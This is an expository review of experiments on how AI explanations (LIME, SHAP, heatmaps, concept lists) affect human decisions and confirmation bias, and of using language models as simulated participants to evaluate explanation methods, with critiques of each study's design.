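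Unfamiliar material may also be harder to judge. In *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026), a study of software engineering, participants rated written requirements as easier to assess when a language model had tailored them to the participants' own work. These are ratings rather than test scores, but they suggest that professionals may perform below their ability on invented examples.

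## Recording the participant's own judgement first

Invented animals and numbered bird species keep participants' prior knowledge out of a study, so they don't help researchers learn how explanations affect people who know the subject. A doctor or an estate agent usually has an opinion about a case before consulting an AI, and hiding the class names removes much of what that opinion is based on.

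Researchers can record participants' own judgements before showing them the AI's answer, then measure how those judgements change. Knowing what each person believed beforehand also lets researchers test for confirmation bias in Nickerson's sense. When a prediction is shown straight away, as in the *HIVE* agreement task, researchers learn only whether participants accept it.

### Lending money to strangers

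Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, took this approach in two studies. In the first, 607 people recruited online played an investment game. In each round, they saw ten characteristics of a borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness, and chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them. If they invested, they got 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

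The game had three stages:

1. Participants made ten decisions without help.
2. They made 20 decisions about new borrowers with the help of an AI. One group saw only its prediction, and the other also saw coloured bars from LIME showing how much each characteristic contributed to it.
3. They decided about the first ten borrowers again, without help. The researchers didn't point out that these were the same people.

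Participants did not learn how their investments had turned out until the end. The researchers used the decisions to estimate how much weight participants gave each characteristic.

Predictions alone did not significantly change these weights in the third stage, but explanations did. The LIME bars presented competitiveness as a strong sign against repayment and patience as a strong sign for it, which participants already tended to believe. After the AI was gone, the explanations had increased the weight on competitiveness by 149% and the weight on patience by 59%. Participants had initially relied most on agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI's predictions. The explanations reduced the weight on agreeableness by 45% while participants could see them, but participants then went back to relying on it as they had before.

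Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn from explanations that confirm their beliefs and forget those that don't. However, the bars for competitiveness and patience were longer than those for agreeableness, so participants may just have remembered the most striking bars. Including a long bar that contradicted participants' beliefs would have made the test better.

The table shows how often participants made the decision that earned them more money.

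| Group | Before the AI (%) | With the AI (%) | After the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7 | 57.5 | 56.5 |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, mainly their decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, participants who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who didn't. The explanations had strengthened a false belief that these borrowers were much less likely to repay, when they repaid almost as often as the others (77% compared with 80%).

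The size of the loss depends on how many borrowers repaid. About 79% did, so someone who always invested would have been right more often than either the participants or the AI (69%). Anything that makes people more suspicious will lower their accuracy in a game like this. If most borrowers had kept the money, the same suspicion could have helped.

### Pricing flats

For their second study, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 people who had worked in the German real estate industry for almost 14 years on average. The participants estimated the asking price per square metre of real flats. The flats differed only in the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district.

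This time, the researchers recorded beliefs directly by having participants set sliders to show how many euros each characteristic added to or subtracted from the price. Participants then priced eight other flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. SHAP, like LIME, divides a prediction among the characteristics that went into it, so a participant might see that a balcony had added 500 euros. Finally, everyone returned to the first flats and set the sliders again.

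On average, participants with explanations changed their stated beliefs by 299 euros, compared with 166 euros for those with no help and 165 for those with only predictions. More than half of the change would therefore have happened without explanations, because people don't give exactly the same answer twice. In a study that recorded judgements before and after an explanation but had no control group, all of the change would appear to come from the explanation.

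To test for confirmation bias, Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as agreeing with a participant if both had a characteristic, such as a balcony, moving the price in the same direction. They then estimated how much a participant's final belief rose for each additional euro in the SHAP value, given the initial belief. Each figure for agreement in the table is the sum of two of their estimates.

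| Participant's confidence in the initial belief | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Confident experts gave an explanation about three times as much weight when it agreed with them. Among people with low confidence, the difference was not statistically significant.

People can give less weight to an explanation they disagree with and still move further towards it, because they start further away. The AI added about 652 euros for a high share of Green voters. If we leave out the smaller terms in the researchers' formula, someone who initially said +200 euros would end up at about +404, a change of 204. Someone who initially said −200 would end up at about +99, a change of 299. The second person would have moved by about 407 if they had given the explanation the weight people gave to agreeing ones.

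This is direct evidence about confirmation bias in its psychological sense, but it can be read in other ways. An expert might remember saying that balconies raise prices, but not by how much. Their second answer will then be positive again, and so closer to a positive SHAP value than to a negative one, even if they learned nothing from the explanation. The formula adjusts for the initial belief only in proportion to its size in euros, so it may not correct for this effect. The article reports the test only for people who saw explanations. Running it on the other two groups would show whether the pattern also appears without explanations.

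The discounting may also be reasonable. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would not weigh an explanation by whether it agreed with them. That is true if they already know how reliable the AI is, but these experts got no feedback on its accuracy. If it told them that balconies lower prices, they had good reason to trust it less, and more reason the surer they were that this was wrong.

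The explanations also affected how participants priced a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. Participants who had seen explanations estimated 6,092 euros per square metre if the district had many Green voters and 3,140 euros if it had few. The estimates were 5,231 and 4,752 euros for people with no help, and 4,600 and 5,141 euros for people with only predictions. The explanation group's gap of nearly 3,000 euros is more than twice what the AI had attributed to Green voters in Frankfurt and Cologne. The estimates were no less accurate overall. Only 59 people had seen explanations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if experts do generalise like this, an explanation can influence decisions made without consulting the AI.

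### How often people change their answer

In a simpler version of the design, participants make a choice, see the AI's suggestion and then choose again. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used this version in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), where 283 online participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students from a table of grades, credits and personal details. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Participants saw its suggestion either without an explanation or with one in the form of highlighting on the important table entries, a bar chart or text.

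Participants changed their first choice 42.9% of the time when the AI disagreed with it and 0.68% of the time when the AI agreed. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by always following the AI.

Bar charts and texts made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer, but not necessarily for good reasons. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw texts switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 76.7% of the time, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 73.3% of the time. Whether the AI was right made little difference to them. Participants with experience of AI were more discerning, with rates of 51.1% and 36.9%.

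As a test, Spillner and colleagues hid in one of the explanations an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that question, and the researchers suggest that people don't read an explanation closely when the AI tells them what they already think. Participants also took about half as long to make their second choice when the AI agreed with them.

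The difference in time is weaker evidence of careful reading than it looks, because it was similar in the group that had no explanation to read. People may spend the extra seconds deciding whether to trust themselves or the AI. The hidden instruction does show that most participants can miss an obvious problem in an explanation they have no reason to question. To test whether disagreement makes them read more carefully, the researchers would have had to hide another instruction in a case where the AI disagreed with the participant.

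People switched far less often in an earlier experiment, reported in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023). Eighty participants judged whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw suggestions from a supposed AI, which the researchers had set up to be right half the time. Half the participants also saw bogus explanations, which the researchers made by picking a line of the lyrics at random and having ChatGPT write a text that gave that line as the main reason for the prediction.

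On average, both groups changed their answer on only 8% of the songs where the AI disagreed with them. They lost little by keeping their first choices, since these were right 63% of the time in one group and 70% in the other. It was also sensible to trust their own judgement because they had heard a clip of each song, while the AI had supposedly seen only the artist, country and lyrics.

Participants given bogus explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, although only 31 people in the two groups filled in the trust questionnaire. Most of those asked found the explanations at least somewhat plausible. None of them remarked that some explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known, such as the singer's delivery.

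### Why people switch mainly after disagreement

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, found almost the same gap as the study of university students. Their 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI's recommendation, scripted to match their diagnosis half the time, in a human-like or a machine-like voice and answered again. Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation differed from it and 1.2% of the time when it matched, with no detectable difference between the voices.

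This experiment tests advice and voice, not explanations. Every recommendation came with a short reason, and no group heard the advice without one.

People have no reason to change an answer the AI has just confirmed, so the gap in switching isn't evidence of confirmation bias. Someone who always obeyed the AI would switch every time it disagreed and never when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that deference could explain the switching, and rely instead on the confidence ratings, which rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. They argue that someone who took both kinds of advice equally seriously would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gained after agreement.

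That argument omits the option to switch answers. Suppose you think your diagnosis is 60% likely and the other two are 20% likely each. You believe the AI is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong diagnosis 15% of the time. If it agrees with you, Bayes' rule raises your confidence to 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 87.5%. If it names one of the others, that diagnosis becomes 54% likely and yours drops to 35%, so switching is the better choice. Your confidence in your final answer therefore rises by 27.5 points when the AI agrees and falls by only 6 when it disagrees, even though you have treated the evidence without bias.

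Among people who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed, confidence fell by only 0.36 points, less than it rose after agreement. This fits confirmation bias, but low trust in the AI could also explain it, because the people who trusted the AI least were the most likely to keep their answer.

Graded estimates, such as the prices of flats, largely avoid the problem. Participants who already expect a balcony to raise the price can still learn from an explanation that gives a different amount.

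### What committing to an answer does

Recording a judgement may also change it. After the Eurovision study, Spillner and colleagues suspected that people had become attached to their first choices. The two experiments gave opposite results on one possible sign of this, the time people took over their first choice. Among the university students, those who took longer were less likely to switch, and the researchers suggest that thinking about an answer makes people attached to it. In the song experiment, people who took longer switched more, which the researchers suggest was because they had been less sure. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment can test them.

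A better test would randomly assign some participants to see the AI's suggestion immediately and compare the two groups' final answers. The 2025 paper cites earlier studies of this kind, in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less often or were less likely to rely on it too much. The researchers also collected data from 150 people who saw the suggestion immediately, but excluded those data from this analysis.

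If answering first makes people more independent, studies that record participants' own judgement first will underestimate how much explanations sway people who normally see the AI's answer straight away. This is probably less of a problem in the flat-pricing study, because participants priced eight other flats before they returned to their first answers, though they could still have remembered some of those answers.

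### Expectations about heatmaps

People have expectations about explanations too. Someone who sees a photograph of a man with a fish, labelled "fish", will expect the heatmap to mark the fish. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, found that blurring such a photograph can shift the GradCAM heatmap to the man, even if the label stays correct. They trained a network to produce the same heatmap for a blurred photograph that an ordinary network would produce for the sharp one. In their user studies, people performed better with these heatmaps and rated them as more truthful and helpful.

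Such ratings are hard to interpret, because the heatmap on the man may correctly show what the ordinary network was using. Participants who reject it may be judging it by where they would have looked themselves, which Pafla and colleagues call explanation confirmation bias. To check for this, researchers can ask participants to mark the parts of a photograph that they think matter before showing them a heatmap, then measure how far the ratings depend on the overlap between the marked parts and the heatmap.

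### Experts and real decisions

This design best suits professionals with their own opinions, and some evidence suggests that agreement with the AI affects them too. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study of pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour in a tissue sample. When the AI repeated a pathologist's mistake, the pathologist became more attached to the mistake. Researchers can see this effect if they record the pathologist's judgement in advance. From the final answer alone, they could not tell whether the mistake came from the pathologist or the AI.

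These experiments differ from ordinary work. Estate agents rarely price a flat from three characteristics, and the people who judged symptoms were not experiencing them. Participants also got no feedback during the task. Bauer and colleagues left it out partly because real users often have to wait for it, for example after hiring someone. But an estate agent who got feedback week after week might learn to discount the AI's explanations if it often mispriced flats, or might learn that its estimates were better than their own.

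### How much could an explanation add?

An explanation can fail to help experts because it is bad, because they misuse it or because they already have the information it provides. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to distinguish these cases. They cite a review of 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

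Their method starts with a decision and a score for each outcome. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The score is 1 if the doctor orders it and the patient has the disease, 0 if the doctor orders it and the patient is healthy, and 0.5 if there is no biopsy. The researchers then calculate two averages:

- the baseline, which is the best score possible for someone who knows only how common the disease is
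- the benchmark, which is the best score possible for someone who makes perfect use of the information about each patient, such as a chest X-ray

They estimate from hospital records that the benchmark is about 0.12 higher than the baseline. As a made-up example of how such a difference can arise, suppose 38% of patients have the disease. Ordering a biopsy for everyone would score 0.38, so without further information, ordering none is better and scores 0.5. Now suppose the X-rays identify a group containing 40% of the patients, of whom 80% have the disease, while only 10% of the remaining patients have it. Ordering biopsies for only the first group scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

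The 0.12 is the most that any explanation could add for a doctor who otherwise ignored the X-rays. Real doctors don't ignore them, so the next step is to estimate how much of the 0.12 their own decisions already capture. If they capture 0.08, an explanation can add at most 0.04. The last step is an experiment in which some doctors get the explanation and others don't. An improvement of 0.01 would then be a quarter of what was possible. For these comparisons, the doctors without explanations should still see the AI's prediction, since the question is what the explanation adds to it.

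Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational doctor would gain nothing from an explanation. A program calculates the explanation from the patient's data and the prediction, so it adds no new information about the patient. An explanation can therefore help only people who would otherwise miss something in the data. This is one reason to expect less benefit for experts, who presumably miss less.

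The researchers can also calculate how well someone could do with the explanation alone. In the medical example, similar past patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations fell far short of the full 0.12. The researchers warn that this ranking may not match how much each explanation helps real people.

The calculation needs a known right answer and a score for each mistake, which not every real decision has. X-rays also contain too much detail to compare directly, so the researchers sort them into groups, and the benchmark depends on how well they do this. A doctor may also notice something about a patient that isn't in the records, and then the benchmark is no longer the best possible score.

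In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, about 79% of borrowers repaid. Someone who knew this and always invested would earn 15.8 units per decision on average, while someone who always followed the AI would earn about 14.8, because the AI turned down 30% of the borrowers who would have repaid. An explanation that persuaded participants to follow the AI every time would therefore have left them worse off than if they had always invested, ignoring both the AI and the borrower's characteristics.

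## Language models as participants, with class names hidden

Several human studies had only about ten people per group, which is too few to rank explanation methods reliably. A language model can cheaply answer the same questions thousands of times, so some researchers now use language models as participants. These models also have prior knowledge, which researchers have tried to neutralise by hiding the class names, but a model can still infer the names from an explanation.

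### How ConSim works

*ConSim*, which Poché, Jacovi and colleagues published in 2025, is a forward-simulation test for explanations made of concepts. A text classifier internally represents each text as a long list of numbers. A concept method looks for patterns in these numbers and describes each one by the words that activate it most. For a classifier that sorts short biographies by occupation, the words for one pattern were "surgeon", "neurosurgery", "surgery", "surgeons" and "surgical". The explanation also gives each pattern's importance for each occupation.

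The language model, or simulator, tries to predict the classifier's outputs in three phases:

1. In the initial phase, it gets a description of the task and a list of the classes. Some versions add the concepts that matter for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. Some versions add the concepts behind each prediction, and others skip this phase.
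3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of the new texts on which the simulator's answer matches the classifier's. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. The researchers divide the 40 texts at random between the last two phases, so an evaluation set may contain a few more or fewer mistakes than ten.

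The researchers ran more than 23,000 of these prompts with the language model GPT-4o-mini, producing over 460,000 predictions for about $7. In *HIVE*, 500 trials with people cost $70.

However, GPT-4o-mini has already learned what a surgeon's biography looks like. When the prompt contained the real class names, its scores were about the same with and without explanations, and the researchers suspected that it was not using the concepts. They therefore also ran versions that replaced the names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1, much as Kim and colleagues did in *HIVE*. With these labels, explanations clearly raised the scores.

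To rank the methods, the researchers compared them in pairs under identical conditions and counted how often each one won. Five of the methods use different mathematical techniques to find patterns, and a sixth treats every single number as a concept. Over all the tests, the order was:

1. non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)
2. sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, tied
4. single numbers as concepts
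5. no explanation
6. principal component analysis
7. singular value decomposition (SVD)

Two larger language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, gave similar rankings on a smaller set of tests, so the ranking doesn't depend on one simulator. The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof people would produce the same ranking.

### What a simulator scores without an explanation

In September 2026, Poché and Jourdan, who had both worked on *ConSim*, published a replication with a larger team, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. It used new classifiers, six datasets and a different main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The methods ranked in broadly the same order, with SVD and principal component analysis again near the bottom.

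The simplest prompt contained the task description and the real class names, but no examples of the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

Because half of the classifier's predictions are mistakes, always naming the true label would score only 0.5. To score more, a simulator has to match some of the mistakes. If it matches every correct prediction and a share *x* of the mistakes, its score is 0.5 + 0.5*x*. A score of 0.7 gives *x* = 0.4, so the simulator must have matched at least 40% of the mistakes. If it matched only 90% of the correct predictions, it must have matched 50% of the mistakes.

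Shen and Huang's participants also guessed many of a classifier's mistakes without help, perhaps for similar reasons. For the biographies, the researchers chose three occupations at a time that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. A surgeon's biography that mostly lists hospital posts could look like a physician's to both the classifier and the simulator. Some of the "mistakes" may also be errors in the dataset, in which case a simulator that reads the text correctly will agree with the classifier.

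Adding explanations changed little. With Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 as simulators, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68 for every type of prompt. Concepts generally added one to three points, while written reasons did not reliably help any of the three. A fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, was less capable and scored lower with every kind of explanation. Written reasons may work better in other tests. The replication cites *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), another study by Hong and Roth, as finding that a model's step-by-step reasons helped much more than scores for individual words. That study used counterfactual simulation instead of forward simulation.

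Either the explanations contained little that the simulators didn't already know, or the simulators didn't use them. One comparison suggests that explanation quality hardly mattered. For "dentist", the sparse autoencoder's words included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Yet both methods had an average score of 0.712 on the dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped most on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where knowing the class names is less useful.

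On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators relied almost entirely on prior knowledge. With the simplest prompt, more than 90% of each simulator's answers matched the true label, but only about half matched the classifier. *ConSim*'s prompt may have contributed to this, because it tells the language model that it is a classifier and has to predict the class, whereas people in simulation tests know that they are predicting a model's output. In the replication, instructions to reproduce the classifier's answer even when the simulator would disagree generally lowered the scores, so better wording alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

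### An explanation that only names the class

Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from immediately answering from prior knowledge, because it must first infer what Class_0 means. To test whether explanations reveal what the hidden classes are, the researchers added a fake concept method in which each class has its own name as a concept.

When the real class names are visible, this explanation is almost useless. It links the class "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon", and it changed the average score by only 0.002. When the names are hidden, it links Class_0 to "surgeon", so the simulator can answer using its prior knowledge of surgeons.

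With class names hidden, the fake method's average score was 0.022 higher than that of the best real method, the sparse autoencoder, and 0.138 higher than the score with no explanation. Yet the fake method contains no information about how the classifier works or when it goes wrong.

Balanced errors make the names harder to work out in any other way, because about half of the examples in the learning phase have the wrong label. With two classes and evenly divided errors, a positive review is as likely to be labelled Class_0 as Class_1, so a simulator can't tell from the examples which is which. Knowing the names helps little in that case. But with three classes, always giving the true label scores 17 points more than blind guessing, and a simulator that also anticipates some of the mistakes will do better still.

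Real methods can reveal the hidden class names too. *ConSim* includes a full example prompt for ten occupations, with concepts from NMF, the top-ranked method. Nine of the ten class names appear in the word lists, each in a list marked as important for that class. Only "physician" is missing, but its lists include "medicine" and "doctors". This prompt shows the real class names, but the version with hidden names presumably had the same lists. SVD's concepts are much less revealing. In the replication's example, the first concept shown for "dentist" has the same words as the one for "physician", and there is none for "surgeon". Part of NMF's advantage over SVD could therefore come from how plainly its concepts name the classes.

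Masking the class names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve this. If the researchers deleted "surgeon" from the list, "neurosurgery" and "surgical" would reveal the class just as well. Deleting every related word would leave little explanation to test. The related words may also be accurate, since a classifier that recognises surgeons probably does respond to "surgery". Researchers therefore can't tell from a high score with hidden names whether the simulator learned something about the classifier or only decoded the labels.

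### Hidden names in human studies

The same could happen with people, although the replication did not test them. Suppose participants see a photograph of a room and explanations for four numbered classes, and one explanation lists "stove" and "sink". They will realise that this class is "kitchen" and can pick it by looking at the photograph. Heatmaps reveal less, because they contain no words or pictures of other members of the class.

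Researchers could measure this by giving one group only the class name as an explanation. If people given the real explanation did no better, the study would provide no evidence that the explanation taught them more than the name.

The numbers from the replication don't apply to people. Language models and text classifiers learn from similar material, so a language model may share more of a classifier's mistakes than a person would. A language model also has the whole prompt available when it answers, while people forget examples, as some of Hase and Bansal's participants did.

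### Recommendations and limits

The replication recommends:

- using more texts that the classifier gets wrong
- including a baseline that gives away the class names
- using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting the results for each
- repeating the tests often enough for stable estimates, and reporting the size of each effect as well as its significance
- choosing new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from prior knowledge

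The first recommendation is risky when there are only two classes. If the classifier is wrong on 80% of the texts, a simulator that detects this in the learning phase can score 80% by always giving the opposite of the true label.

The replication's simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason first might imitate a classifier better, but they also have more prior knowledge of the subject. The researchers did not try to avoid tasks that were in the simulators' training data, and they reported the fake method's results only for Qwen-3.5-9B.

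### Comparing language models with people

*ConSim* justifies its use of language models mainly by citing *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024). That paper gave seven language models the tasks from a human study comparing counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which state what led to an output. Some tasks were about a familiar subject, the alcohol limit for driving, and others were about the safety of an unknown chemical. The language models reproduced most of the human study's conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers. The 2024 paper did not test word lists like those in *ConSim*, so it offers little support for that ranking.

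Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 models with the results of five human studies. They argue that a language model can be useful even if its scores differ from people's, provided it puts the explanations in the same order. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ be the amounts by which the language model's averages differ from them. The order is certain to stay the same if

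|*ε*₁ − *ε*₂| < |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|

In one of the human studies, people scored 63.6% after learning from counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A language model that scored ten points higher than people with both would keep the same order, but one that scored seven points higher with counterfactual explanations and ten points higher with causal ones would get 70.6% and 71.4%, reversing it. Differences between explanations in human studies are often this small. A language model that is better than people at decoding hidden names could easily reverse the order of two explanations if only one of them reveals the names.

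In another study, healthcare professionals tried to improve a classifier using one of three types of explanation. The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five models had a 95% interval entirely above zero. With three options, half of all possible orders correlate positively with any given order, so a positive correlation alone is weak evidence of agreement. The results are stronger for film recommendations, where GPT-5's average ratings across six types of explanation had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, although GPT-5 may have been trained on the published results.

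Kenny and colleagues also had to deal with prior knowledge. In the study of counterfactual and causal explanations, people learned about blood alcohol levels. Language models have probably learned the formula for these, so the researchers gave the models invented data with variables called x1, x2 and so on. The people and the models therefore did different tasks.

Hong and Roth compared volunteers with two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, at predicting other models' answers to follow-up questions. The volunteers had to answer yes or no every time and could express doubt only through a low confidence rating. The language models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer.

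An explanation can therefore raise a language model's score just by making it decline less often. The table shows results for follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers. The last two columns, which are not from the study, estimate what the language models would have scored if they had tossed a coin instead of declining.

| Participant | Guessed, no explanation (%) | Guessed, explanation (%) | Correct, no explanation (%) | Correct, explanation (%) | With coin tosses, no explanation (%) | With coin tosses, explanation (%) |
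|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 | 91 | 48 | 81 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 92 | 66 | 81 | 78 | 85 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 47 |

Coin tosses would cut the language models' gains from 33 to 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 15 to 7 for GPT-4.1. Even so, both gained much more than people, who improved by one point. The comparison is inexact because people answered only a sample of the questions and saw two kinds of explanation, while the language models' figures are for step-by-step reasoning only. A few other rows in Hong and Roth's tables must also contain errors, since they list more correct answers than guesses.

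GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as people on about 60% of the questions they answered. Two respondents who are right 61% and 80% of the time would agree on 57% of yes-or-no questions if their mistakes were unrelated, so 60% is only slightly better than that. GPT-4.1 agreed with people slightly less often, about 57% of the time on average, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for a person.

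The replication's advice to use new tasks may cause a similar problem. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot stand in for people in situations too far from their training data. Simulators can answer familiar tasks without the explanation, but there is less reason to expect them to respond as people would on unfamiliar ones. Researchers could check whether they do by giving a small group of people the same texts, explanations and rules for guessing.
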